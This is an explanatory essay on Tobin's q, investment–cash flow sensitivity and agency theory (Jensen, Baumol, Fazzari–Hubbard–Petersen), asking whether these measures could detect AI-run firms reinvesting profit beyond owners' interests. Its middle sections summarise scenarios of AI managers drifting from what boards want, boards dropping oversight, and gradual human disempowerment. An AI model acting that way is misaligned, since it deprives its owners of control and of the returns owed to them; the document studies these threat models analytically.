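# Tobin's q and investment–cash flow sensitivity as tests for capital retained beyond profitable uses

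## The two tests and the question about AI-run firms

Tobin's q compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its capital, meaning its buildings, machines and other lasting assets. Investment–cash flow sensitivity measures how closely a firm's spending on such assets follows the cash it earns. Economists have used both measures to look for firms that keep money their owners could put to better use elsewhere. Some writers on AI worry about a more extreme case, in which AI-run companies keep producing and expanding after people have stopped benefiting. If that happened, the companies' accounts and share prices might show it, and these two measures are the obvious ones to try.

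### One firm with 100 to spend

Suppose a firm earns 100 in cash this year, after paying its workers, suppliers, repair bills and taxes. Its managers can keep the money in the firm (retention) or give it to the owners through dividends or share buybacks (payout). The better choice for the owners depends on what the firm could do with the money and what they could do with it themselves. If investors can get 8% a year elsewhere at the same risk, the firm's cost of capital is 8%.

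The firm now has two possible projects. A new production line costs 40 and will bring in 12% a year indefinitely, or 4.8 a year. An investor who wants an 8% return would pay 60 for that income (4.8 divided by 0.08), so the line is worth more than it costs. A second plant, in a market that already has too many plants, costs 60 and will bring in 5%, or 3 a year. The same investor would pay only 37.5 for that.

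| What the managers do | Cash to owners now | Value of new projects | Total for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Build the line, pay out the rest | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Build both | 0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

Building both leaves the owners worse off than building nothing, even though it makes the firm bigger and raises its yearly profit by 7.8. We therefore can't tell from growing profits alone whether a firm invests too much.

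Marginal q does settle it. It is the market value that one more unit of investment adds, divided by what that unit costs. For the production line it is 60/40, or 1.5. For the second plant it is 37.5/60, or about 0.63. An investment with a marginal q below 1 loses value for the owners, and economists call this overinvestment. A manager might do it anyway, because running a larger firm tends to bring more pay, prestige and security. This motive is usually called empire building.

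The economist Michael Jensen, who in 1986 attributed much wasteful investment to spare cash, defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns at least the cost of capital. Here that is 60, whatever the managers do with it. Financial journalists use the same term for operating cash flow minus capital spending. On that definition, the firm that builds both plants has a free cash flow of zero, so a reader could miss that it had 60 in Jensen's sense and wasted all of it.

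### From one project to a whole firm

Outsiders rarely see a firm's list of projects, so they can't calculate marginal q from its accounts, but they can see the price of the whole firm. Tobin's q, also called average q, is the market value of the firm divided by the replacement cost of its capital. Many studies use the book value from the accounts instead of replacement cost, which is hard to find. The ratio is named after James Tobin, who built a theory of investment around it in the late 1960s. In his theory, firms should buy more capital when the market values it at more than it costs to buy.

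Leaving aside this year's 100, suppose the firm's existing plant would cost 1,000 to replace and will keep earning 100 a year, and that the cost of capital is 8%. If investors expect to receive all of those earnings, they will value the firm at 1,250, so q is 1.25. If they instead expect managers to reinvest 60 of every 100 in projects that earn 5%, the owners get 40 in the first year, and the payout grows by 3% a year (60% of profit, reinvested at 5%). That stream is worth 40/(0.08 − 0.03), or 800, so q is 0.8. The plant is equally good in both cases, but q is lower in the second because investors expect managers to reinvest profit at less than the cost of capital.

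The first test applies this idea by checking whether a firm keeps investing when q is below 1. Its main weakness is that a firm with a very profitable old business can waste a lot of money before its average q falls below 1. In the example where q was 1.25, the next project might still be the second plant, with a marginal q of 0.63. The markdown also depends on investors expecting the waste.

The second test is whether investment follows cash when the firm's opportunities have not changed. Suppose our firm wins an old lawsuit and receives another 50. The production line is still the only project worth building, so the managers should still spend 40 and pay out the rest. If they invest 30 more than they would have without the windfall, they have put 60% of it into investment that the firm's opportunities don't explain.

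Windfalls as clean as that are rare. Researchers more often take many firms over many years and fit an equation of this form, where K is the capital stock:

investment/K = a + b × q + c × (cash flow/K) + error

The coefficient c is the investment–cash flow sensitivity. A value of 0.6 means that each extra dollar of cash flow goes with an extra 60 cents of investment, comparing firms or years with the same q. The q term is a proxy for investment opportunities. If it is a poor proxy, c will include some of the effect of opportunities that q misses, since firms tend to earn more cash when their prospects improve.

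The second difficulty is more about what the sensitivity means than how it is measured. Suppose another firm could build the same 12% production line but has only 10 in the bank. Lenders can't tell its good project from other firms' bad ones, so they want 15%, and the firm waits. Economists call this a financing constraint, meaning that outside money costs the firm more than its own. When a windfall of 50 arrives, the firm builds the line at once. Its investment rises with its cash, as the empire builder's did, but this time the owners gain. A high sensitivity can therefore appear whether managers waste money or invest it well, and telling the two apart requires evidence on whether the extra investment was worth its cost.

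### Why anyone would apply them to AI

Economists designed both tests with human managers in mind. The case for applying them to AI begins with a fictional story about what AI researcher Andrew Critch calls the production web. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several versions of the story.

In the first version, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't automate begin to fall behind their competitors, so the software spreads, in some places taking over even the chief executive's job. Largely automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading mostly with one another and with manufacturers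 whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this network needs no input from companies outside it. Machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Critch writes that one could loosely describe each company's objective as "maximizing production" in its industry, though the real objectives are large, opaque sets of parameters that training tuned to yield productive business practices. For some time people do very well because goods are plentiful and cheap, so a court that judges companies by consumer welfare finds no harm to act on. Regulators lose the paper trail once the companies stop using human-run banks. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the companies go on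 to use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch then changes the details, so that engineers automate before managers do or banks keep up by automating themselves, but the ending stays the same. The moral is that competitive pressure to produce leads to this ending whichever person or machine takes each step, and without any AI system plotting against anyone.

The production web includes workers, customers, regulators and boards of directors but gives shareholders no part, which is odd to a reader from finance. Commenters asked why a company would maximize production if its AI managers did what shareholders wanted. A well-behaved automated firm would also trade at machine speed and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then give the proceeds to its owners. Competition may force every firm to invest heavily, but that doesn't determine who eventually gets the returns.

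Critch answered that boards would choose to relax their control. In this scenario, the AI chief executive at first checks in regularly. But the check-ins slow the company down and rivals have dropped theirs, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even after it warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board would like all the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Over time, organizations with no plan for their resources except to acquire more of them crowd out the rest. The critics replied that a manager that pleases the board from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a textbook case of a misaligned AI (one that doesn't do what its principals want), and that the remedy is to build a better one.

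That exchange depends on a distinction that matters for both tests. A firm can postpone payout because reinvestment earns its owners more than they could get elsewhere, or it can have stopped working towards payout altogether. The two may look much the same to outsiders for many years.

### The economic argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this sort of story into a general argument about the economy, culture and the state. The economic part starts from the current system, in which consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. People have money to spend mostly because firms need their work, and firms make what people want because people have the money to buy it. This serves human needs reasonably well without anyone planning it, but it depends on human work being worth paying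 for.

If AI can do nearly all cognitive work more cheaply, wages stop being people's main source of income, and people matter less as consumers. AI systems also take over decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't, and investors move their capital to businesses that can expand by copying software. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. In this argument, the result requires no coordinated grab for power by AI systems.

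In the milder of their two outcomes, people stay well off in absolute terms and the economy looks healthy by the usual statistics, but almost all economic activity might eventually go into AI operations, "such as building vast computing infrastructure", for purposes unrelated to human wants. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

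To measure how far such a shift has gone, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. These measures would show how much AI systems are deciding, but not whether the decisions are bad for anyone, since a firm could hand every investment decision to an AI and make its shareholders rich. A test for overinvestment is meant to show whether the decisions are bad for owners. It doesn't show whether they are bad for workers or customers, because a firm could have a high q and be of no use to either.

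### The shareholder reply

The most direct objection is that people would still own the firms. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts that human wages would disappear but argues that people would keep their economic power. The people who own capital today will, by default, continue to own it. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from ever more copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the hardware. If that failed, governments could tax the wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

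Competition doesn't obviously support the other side's argument. An owner who wants to keep up with rivals can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and never check on it. The owner gives up oversight but keeps title to the proceeds. The notes' author expects wealth to become heavily concentrated among the few people who hold capital, which is a serious problem but a different one from all humans losing out. The author guesses that total human disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

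*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* imagines that everyone with savings tells the same powerful AI to earn the highest possible return. The fastest-growing firms put all their surplus into the next best market, never become too big to manage, and merge until perhaps one conglomerate is left. That conglomerate retains all its profits but still belongs to its shareholders, some of whom hold extremely large stakes. Full reinvestment therefore need not hurt owners, and a retention rate of 100% is not by itself evidence that a firm has escaped their control. Judging that also requires knowing what the retained money earns.

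*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case against its own view, and its author found that case more convincing than expected. In that scenario, dozens or hundreds of companies sell AI products, and systems that pursue some aims of their own prove commercially useful. People get used to this, decide that an AI is entitled to the resources it spends on its own projects, and no longer want to hear where the trend leads. Careful investors keep their shares, but they are a shrinking minority, and human claims cover less and less of economic activity. This route is less direct than Critch's and requires a large change in what owners will tolerate.

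### Ownership without control

The other line of response is that people will hold the shares, but the shares may not be worth much to them. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay cross-posted to the forum LessWrong, uses the European landed aristocracy as its central example. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and political power. Within a century or two they became a minor force, in many countries without violence.

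Several of the essay's reasons concern dilution. The valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and it may change again, to computing power or AI systems themselves. Investors can't buy a share of everything, because the fastest growth happens in new firms that no index fund holds. Some of the gains always go to newcomers who understand the new business better than their backers do. These losses compound. If incumbents lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have half of their original share after about 69 rounds, and if they lose half each time, they have about 3% of it after five. This calculation assumes that incumbents never win back any of their share, which seems too strong. Readers of the essay also pointed out that the heirs of the nobility are still, on average, very rich.

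Tobin's q and the sensitivity of investment to cash flow are poor tests for dilution. New industries could shrink the old owners' share of the economy while every firm served its own shareholders faithfully, and neither test would show a problem.

The essay's last reason is the one that bears on retained profit. Shareholders already have little say in what their companies do. Managers know the business and care about it every day, while an investor with a small stake in each of several hundred companies has little reason to study any of them. The control investors do have serves mostly to prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would widen the gap because they would be faster, better informed and probably cleverer than the people overseeing them, and would work in industries that outsiders find hard to follow. Owners might keep all their legal rights but lose the practical ability to get their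 money out.

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another who can't fully watch. Jensen had the same problem in mind with human managers. One reader answered that well-aligned AI would abolish it. The reader argued that if aristocrats with a given share of the capital had also had the same share of industrialists and workers wholly devoted to enriching them, they would have come through the Industrial Revolution well. That seems right. Both sides expect people to hold the shares, but they disagree about whether AI managers will do what shareholders want when shareholders can't check, and nobody can settle that by reasoning alone.

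### A firm that nobody has observed

None of these writers frames the matter as corporate finance, but one can state the feared case in those terms. It is a hypothetical self-expanding AI-run firm, whose AI systems decide what happens to profit and reinvest it whether or not the owners gain. Reinvesting regardless of the owners' gain distinguishes it from a conglomerate that retains all its profit because its projects are good.

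The businesses in the news in late 2026 don't come close to it. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, is considering a new kind of company with an AI agent as its legal manager. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that no one had yet introduced the draft bill in the legislature. The plan's backers explained in Fortune (2026) that each company would still have a human or corporate owner, a "single member" who must keep it adequately funded. Under the bill, the company could operate only inside a supervised trial. Among existing ventures, the start-up Skyfall AI announced in November that its software was running three small businesses it had bought, with a human owner setting the goals and the spending rules. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) earned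 no revenue in 72 hours, so they had no profit to retain.

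## What theory predicts for firms run for owners and firms run for growth

No self-expanding AI-run firm is available to study, so both tests rest on theories of how ordinary firms invest. If a firm is run for its owners, its investment should depend on q, and how much cash it has should make no difference. If managers want growth for its own sake, cash should affect investment a good deal. Both predictions require assumptions that real firms often violate.

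### Why an owner-run firm should follow q

The idea goes back to Tobin's *A General Equilibrium Approach To Monetary Theory* (1969), which is mostly about how money and government debt affect the economy. In Tobin's model, q can differ from 1 for a while but returns to 1 in the long run. Tobin wrote that the rate of investment should be related, "if to anything, to q".

The usual explanation for why firms don't carry out every profitable project at once is that expanding fast is expensive. Firms have to plan for the new machines, retrain workers and interrupt production, and doing all this in half the time more than doubles the cost. Groth (2017), in *Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q*, cites evidence that in a year firms close only about a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want.

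Groth's lecture notes derive the investment rule from the problem of a single firm. At any time, the cash available to owners is

cash = F(K, L) − wL − I − G(I, K)

where F is what the firm can produce with capital K and labour L, w is the wage, I is spending on new capital goods, and G is the cost of installing them. One unit of capital goods costs 1. The capital stock changes by I − δK, where δ is the share that wears out. Managers who work for the owners choose L and I so that the present value of all future cash is as large as possible.

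Investment lowers cash today and leaves more capital for later. To weigh one against the other, let q be the value to the firm of one more unit of installed capital. The managers should then maximize

F(K, L) − wL − I − G(I, K) + q(I − δK)

which is today's cash plus the value of the change in the capital stock. One more unit of investment costs 1 to buy and some extra amount to install, written G_I, and it adds q. The managers should therefore invest up to the point where

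1 + G_I = q

This is marginal q, since a unit of capital goods costs 1. Under the best investment plan, the return on a unit of installed capital must exactly equal the cost of capital. That return is what the unit adds to output, plus what it saves on later installation and any change in its own value, minus wear. Solving this equality forward in time shows that marginal q is the present value of everything the unit will add to cash flow, discounted for both the cost of capital and wear.

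For an equation that researchers can estimate, we need a formula for installation costs. A common choice is

G = (β/2) × (I/K − m)² × K

where m is the rate of investment that the firm can manage without disruption and β measures how steeply costs rise beyond it. (Groth's version sets m to zero.) The extra cost of one more unit is then β(I/K − m). Putting this into the rule above gives

I/K = m + Q/β, with Q = q − 1

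A firm with capital of 1,000, m of 10% and β of 10 invests 12% of its capital, or 120, if q is 1.2, and 130 if q is 1.3. Like the lawsuit windfall described earlier, an extra 50 in cash should change neither figure. If the firm lost 50, it would borrow the money and invest just as much.

The assumption about borrowing is weak. Groth takes it from Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller's theorem that, without tax distortions, hidden information or trouble enforcing contracts, how a firm finances itself doesn't affect which investments it should make. Under those conditions, q already includes the firm's prospects, so the coefficient on cash flow in the investment regression is zero. But Gugler notes in *Marginal q, Tobin's q, cash flow, and investment* that studies going back more than 40 years almost always find a positive relation between cash flow and investment.

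A positive coefficient doesn't by itself prove that managers are doing anything wrong, because the prediction of zero also depends on the shape of the installation costs. The paper *Fixed Costs* finds that investment no longer rises steadily with marginal q when firms pay a lump sum each time they adjust their capital. Depending on the other assumptions, the two can even be negatively correlated.

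### When average q can stand in for marginal q

Researchers can observe average q but not marginal q, so they need to know when the two are equal. Fumio Hayashi gave the conditions in 1982. In Groth's statement of the theorem, they amount to this:

- The firm is too small to affect the prices it pays and receives.
- Doubling capital and labour doubles output.
- Doubling capital and investment doubles the cost of installation.
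- The firm follows the plan that maximizes its value.

These conditions are enough because a firm with twice the capital of another can do everything the smaller firm does on double the scale. It will produce twice the cash at every date, so it is worth twice as much. Value is therefore proportional to capital, and if the average unit of capital is worth 1.2, so is the next one. If returns diminish as the firm grows, the next unit is worth less than the average one, and average q overstates marginal q.

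Hayashi's result assumes that firms maximize value, so a researcher who uses average q to look for empire builders is relying on a theorem that does not cover them. Share prices must also reflect the cash that owners will eventually get, or average q will mostly measure investors' optimism.

Hayashi's model can still be useful. In *Investment and Value* (2008), Eberly, Rebelo and Vincent fitted several investment models to data on individual US firms, and the two that did best were both based on Hayashi's. They concluded that investment regressions, in which cash flow usually helps explain investment, are a poor way to judge the model.

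Monopoly profit is the most troublesome exception for our purposes. Imagine the only producer of some good. Each plant costs 100, lasts forever, makes 10 units a year and has no running costs. The cost of capital is 10%, so a plant has to add at least 10 a year to be worth building. With one plant the firm can sell its output at 2.90 per unit, and each further plant pushes the price down by 0.10. If investors expect the firm to stay as it is and pay out all its income, its accounts look like this:

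| Plants | Price | Yearly income | Market value | Replacement cost | Average q | Marginal q of last plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 11 | 1.90 | 209 | 2,090 | 1,100 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 1.50 | 225 | 2,250 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

Managers working for the owners would stop at ten plants, because the eleventh would add only 9 a year. Average q is then 2, even though no further plant is worth building. If the firm spent another 1,000 on ten plants that added nothing to its yearly income, it would double in size, and average q would fall only to 1. A test for investment at a q below 1 would detect none of this waste.

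Some monopolists do pass Hayashi's test, but they are a special case. Groth, citing work by Andrew Abel, points out that a firm that sets its own prices may still have a cash flow that doubles when its capital, labour and investment all double, and its average q then equals its marginal q. *Tobin's q, Economic Rents, and the Optimal Stock of Capital* argues that, once a firm's earlier investments earn such extra profits, even changes in marginal q need not match changes in the firm's best size.

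### Managers who want sales or growth

Now suppose the monopolist's managers don't run the firm for its owners. In 1959 William Baumol proposed that large firms with few competitors maximize sales revenue, as long as profit doesn't fall below some minimum. Such managers would build 15 plants, the number that brings in the most revenue. The owners' profit would be 75 a year after a 10% charge on the capital, compared with 100 at ten plants. If the owners could insist on at least 90, the managers would have to stop at 13 plants.

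Baumol thought managers care about sales partly because falling sales reduce a firm's market power and put off customers, retailers and lenders, which even a profit-minded manager would want to avoid. He also thought that managers' pay and the range of activities they control depend more directly on a firm's size than on its profit.

Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces the model partly to their letters. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained that Baumol's draft had firms pursuing sales when they set prices but profits when they decided what to invest. Baumol conceded that sales and profits could not both be a firm's main goal, and settled on the minimum profit as a compromise. In 1962 he changed the model so that managers maximize the growth of sales and seek profit to pay for expansion.

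Robin Marris made a similar argument in a 1963 article and a 1964 book. In his model, managers maximize the growth of the firm's capital and finance much of it with retained earnings. Koutsoyiannis (1975) describes two limits on this growth. One is the number and skill of the people available to manage the expansion. The other is financial and comes from the managers' wish to keep their jobs. Growing faster than is good for the owners lowers the ratio of the firm's market value to its assets. Marris called this the valuation ratio, and it is essentially Tobin's q. If it falls far enough, someone can buy the firm cheaply and dismiss the managers.

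A growth-seeking manager has good reason to want profits, and differs from an owner mainly once the good projects run out. The owner then wants the remaining cash paid out, while the manager looks for something else to build. If the manager's growth depends on retained earnings, extra cash will lead to extra investment even when q is unchanged, which is the pattern the investment–cash flow test is designed to detect. Tobin's q should work less well as a test, because fear of a takeover may lead managers to keep q high enough that no one notices a problem. Where no outsider can buy control, managers don't face that threat, and q could fall much further.

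### Jensen on spare cash and debt

Marris's theory concerns managers in any business who want growth. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, described which firms are most likely to waste money and what might stop them.

Like Baumol, Jensen thought that growth brings managers higher pay and more resources to control. He added that firms often reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses, and promotions require new positions to fill. The pressure to grow can therefore come from within the organization even if the chief executive is not unusually greedy.

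Spare cash lets managers act on these motives without asking investors for money. A firm that sells new shares or bonds has to put its plans in front of investment bankers and analysts, and the price investors pay reflects what they think of those plans. Paying out cash therefore leaves managers with less to spend now and makes it more likely that they will have to face investors later.

Competition would normally limit the waste, but Jensen thought it was often weaker in new lines of business and those with unusually high returns. High-return businesses also tend to produce the most free cash flow in Jensen's sense. Together with the monopoly example, this weakens the first test, because the firms with the most money to waste are often those whose average q is the least reliable guide to their next project.

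Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, emphasizes that Jensen's argument depends on firms having both a large cash flow from existing business and a shortage of good new projects. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which had both. Without the cash, managers would have to persuade investors to fund them, and with enough good projects, there would be little cash left to waste.

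Suppose a firm has 100 of cash each year and good projects that need 40. Its managers could promise a yearly dividend of 60. Jensen considered this a weak promise, because managers can cut the dividend later, although the share price usually falls sharply when they do. Or the firm can borrow 600 at 10% and use the money to buy back its own shares. It then owes 60 a year in interest, and its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay. This commits the managers to paying out the spare cash, provided that they give the 600 to shareholders rather than keep it, which would leave them with more to waste. Jensen expected debt to matter less for fast-growing firms with good projects and no spare cash, because they have to go back to investors regularly anyway.

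But cash flow varies from year to year, while interest has to be paid regardless. René Stulz modeled this problem in 1990. In his model, shareholders can't see how much cash the firm has or how good its projects are. Managers always want to invest more, so investors can't believe them when they say they need extra money. Limiting managers' cash therefore prevents bad projects but also some good ones.

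Suppose a firm has cash of 70 in a lean year and 130 in a good year, and the two are equally likely. In either year, it can put up to 40 into projects worth 1.50 for every 1 spent. Any further spending goes into projects worth 0.60 for every 1 spent. The managers take the best projects first, spend all the cash they have, and can't raise more.

| Yearly debt payment | Value gained in lean year | Value gained in good year | Average |
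|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | −16 | −4 |
| 30 | +20 | −4 | +8 |
| 60 | +5 | +8 | +6.5 |

The best payment here is 30, even though it leaves the managers 60 to waste in every good year. Raising it to 60 would halve that waste, but the firm would lose three-quarters of its good projects in a lean year. If insurance kept the firm's cash at 100 every year, a payment of 60 would leave exactly 40 for the good projects, and the gain would be 20 every year. This is why Stulz notes that managing risk can make debt more useful.

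The example also shows both meanings of a high sensitivity in one firm. With a payment of 60, the managers invest 10 in a lean year and 70 in a good one, so the sensitivity is 1. The managers put half of the extra 60 into projects that the owners badly want and waste the other half.

### What has changed since Jensen wrote

Stulz presents Jensen's later work mostly as an extension of these ideas, and disputes the claim in some obituaries and commentaries that Jensen gave them up late in life. In 1993 Jensen applied the theory to industries where new technology and foreign competition had left too much capacity, and argued that managers destroyed value by refusing to shrink. He estimated that General Motors' spending on research and capital in the 1980s exceeded the rise in its value by $100 billion.

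A 2005 paper examined what happens when shares are overpriced, whereas the earlier papers had assumed that markets price shares correctly. When shares are overpriced, managers have a reason to keep the price up with tactics that destroy value in the long run. This is a problem for tests that rely on q, because a firm's q could be at its highest while its managers are doing the most damage.

DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, write that the theory radically changed their field's understanding of payouts. They also report that firms in the "distribution phase", when they return money to owners, dominate US public markets by value and earnings.

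Kahle and Stulz (2020), in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, found that US public industrial firms paid out over three times as much per year in 2000–2019 as in 1971–1999, after inflation. Higher income accounted for 37% of the increase and a higher payout rate for 63%. Firms also paid out a larger share of their free cash flow, measured from accounting data because Jensen's version can't be observed. These findings are consistent with owners having become better at getting money out of firms, but firms were also older and larger in the later period, and both age and size tend to raise payouts.

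A large payout doesn't prove that a firm had money to spare. Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz (2024), in *Financing Payouts*, found that 43% of firms that pay out also raise capital in the same year, and that outside money, mostly debt, finances 31% of all payouts. Some of these debt-financed payouts may be the kind of commitment Jensen recommended, though Farre-Mensa and colleagues link payout financing to how profitable, moderately growing firms manage debt and cash together.

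### Two reasons for a low q

Overpriced shares can make q higher than a firm's projects justify, and q can also be low for reasons unrelated to those projects.

Suppose that a firm earns a return r on all its capital, old and new, and retains a share b of its profit each year. (This b is unrelated to the regression coefficient.) If its capital is K, its first payout is (1 − b)rK, and later payouts grow at the rate br. As in the earlier example, the firm's value is the first payout divided by the cost of capital i less the growth rate, provided that i is the higher of the two. Dividing by K gives

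q = (1 − b)r/(i − br)

With i at 10%, q comes out as follows:

| Return on capital | Nothing retained | Half retained | 70% retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Retention raises q when the firm earns more than the cost of capital and lowers it when the firm earns less. If the firm earns exactly the 10% cost of capital, owners don't care how much it retains. The bottom row shows that most of the gap between a low q and 1 can come from past bad investments. A firm that earns 8% has a q of 0.80 without any reinvestment, and retaining half its profit lowers q by only another 0.13.

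All of this assumes that investors believe they will get the payouts. Suppose they see only a 40% chance that the firm that earns 12% and retains half will ever pay them, and expect nothing otherwise. Its q falls from 1.5 to 0.6, which is lower than the q of the firm that earns 8% and can be trusted to pay, even though every project of the 12% firm is worth building. The two firms would have the same q if investors put the chance at about 44%. For a self-expanding AI-run firm, the chance might be close to zero, and q would then be close to zero however well the firm chose its projects.

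The two firms also need different remedies. The 8% firm should stop reinvesting, which would raise its q from 0.67 to 0.80. The 12% firm does not need to change its investment. Its q would move back towards 1.5 if it could convince investors that it would pay out cash, for instance by taking on the kind of debt Jensen described.

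## Regressions on company accounts: the Fazzari–Hubbard–Petersen and Kaplan–Zingales dispute

Economists in the 1950s often argued that investment is linked to cash flow because firms find it hard to raise outside money and so invest what they earn. Most investment researchers dropped this idea in the mid-1960s because Modigliani and Miller's theorem gave them a reason to leave finance out of their models. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) revived it in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, and many later studies used their method to look for financing constraints. The dispute over this method also matters to anyone using the same regression to look for waste.

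### Why outside money might cost more

Fazzari and colleagues began with reasons why a dollar from investors may cost a firm more than a dollar it has earned, including issue costs and taxes. In the early 1970s, issuing shares cost about 14% of the proceeds for issues under $1 million and about 4% for issues over $100 million. The US also taxed dividends more heavily than capital gains, so shareholders did better if a firm kept its profit than if it paid the profit out and sold them new shares.

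Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen put most weight on managers knowing more about their firm than investors do. Suppose half of all firms are really worth 150 and the other half 50, and investors can't tell them apart, so they value every firm at 100. A good firm that sells shares at that price gives up about 1.50 of real value for each 1 it raises. Its existing shareholders therefore gain only if the new project is worth more than 1.50 for each 1 it costs. The firm will issue shares only for projects with a marginal q above 1.5, and it passes up projects with a marginal q of 1.2 or 1.4 that it would have funded with its own money.

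Lenders have a similar problem, so they limit what they lend or attach conditions. Fazzari and colleagues call the result a financing hierarchy. A firm spends its own earnings first, then borrows at a cost that rises with its debts, and sells shares only when its projects are very good. A mature firm with more cash than its projects need can fund them all from earnings, so a fall in cash should reduce its dividend, not its investment. A young firm may have projects that are worth funding from its own earnings but not worth issuing shares for, in which case it will invest roughly what it earns plus what it can borrow.

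### Sorting 422 manufacturers by their dividends

Accounts don't show how much investors distrust a firm, so Fazzari and colleagues used dividends as a sign of costly outside finance. A firm that finds outside money expensive has good reason to keep nearly everything it earns. If outside money is cheap, a firm's dividend policy should have little to do with how it invests, because it can borrow when cash runs short.

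Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen used data from Value Line, an investment research company, on 422 US manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They kept only firms whose sales had grown after inflation, to avoid counting firms that paid no dividends because they had no profits. Forty-nine firms paid out less than 10% of their income as dividends in at least ten of the fifteen years. Another 39 paid out between 10% and 20% for at least as long. The remaining 334 formed the high-dividend group.

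They then regressed investment on q and cash flow, with a separate constant for each firm and each year. In effect, this compares a firm's good years with its bad years, after allowing for recessions and other events that affected all firms.

| Group | Firms | Income retained | Yearly growth in real sales | Average q | Cash-flow coefficient, 1970–75 | Cash-flow coefficient, 1970–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
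| Low dividends | 49 | 94% | 13.7% | 3.8 | 0.670 | 0.461 |
| Middle | 39 | 83% | 8.7% | 2.4 | 0.349 | 0.363 |
| High dividends | 334 | 58% | 4.6% | 1.6 | 0.254 | 0.230 |

Over the full period, an extra dollar of cash flow went with 46 cents of extra investment in the low-dividend firms and 23 cents in the high-dividend firms. The gap was wider in the early 1970s, when most of the 49 low-dividend firms were young and little known. Value Line was following only ten of them by 1973 and filled in the earlier data for the rest when it added them later. The narrowing gap fits the idea that the problem was investors' ignorance about these firms, since investors should learn more about a successful firm as it ages.

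Fazzari and colleagues based their argument on the difference between the groups because they couldn't fully explain the coefficient of 0.230 for high-dividend firms. Those firms could have cut dividends to keep investing, so a shortage of cash shouldn't have held them back much. The most likely explanation was that q measures investment opportunities poorly. If its error is about the same size in every group, it raises every coefficient by the same amount, and only the remaining gap of 0.231 reflects the cost of outside money.

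When they added sales to the regression, the coefficients fell to 0.286 for low-dividend firms and 0.086 for high-dividend firms, still a gap of 0.20. They also looked at cash in the bank at the start of the year, which is a weaker sign of new opportunities than that year's profits. An extra dollar in the bank went with about 11 cents of extra investment in the low-dividend group and only 1 cent in the high-dividend group, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero.

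### Early doubts, including waste

When the study first appeared, James Poterba doubted that the errors in q would cancel out, because q may be a worse measure for small, low-dividend firms than for mature ones. Christopher Sims argued that a young firm may learn more about its future from this year's earnings than an old one does. The young firm's investment would then follow its cash flow more closely even if it could raise as much money as it wanted. Sims also worried that sorting by dividends might pick out firms whose cash happened to match their investment needs.

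Alan Blinder thought the result for the high-dividend firms was too strong. Their capital stock averaged about $2 billion, and he could not believe that lending to one of them was like buying a used car from a stranger. He suggested that the managers of large firms may treat internal funds as free and spend them because they are there.

Fazzari and colleagues had considered this possibility, which they called "managerial waste", and thought it could not explain their main result. Wasteful managers should be most common in large, mature or declining firms, but the sensitivity was highest in fast-growing firms with a high q. In the mature group, the cash flow coefficient shrank when they added sales to the regression, and cash in the bank had no effect on investment. Poterba, however, noted in the discussion that a firm holding a lot of cash attracts takeover bids. Managers who like to spend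 may therefore invest the money as it comes in, so finding no effect from cash in the bank would not rule out waste.

The two tests for overinvestment also point to different firms in this sample. Anyone looking for high sensitivity would start with the low-dividend firms. But their median q was 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the high-dividend firms, so a search for firms that invest despite a low q would start with the high-dividend group.

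### Reading the annual reports

For nearly a decade, researchers applied the method to other groups of firms without checking directly whether the firms whose investment was sensitive to cash flow were short of money. Kaplan and Zingales (1997) went back to the 49 low-dividend firms in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* and concluded that these sensitivities are not useful measures of financing constraints.

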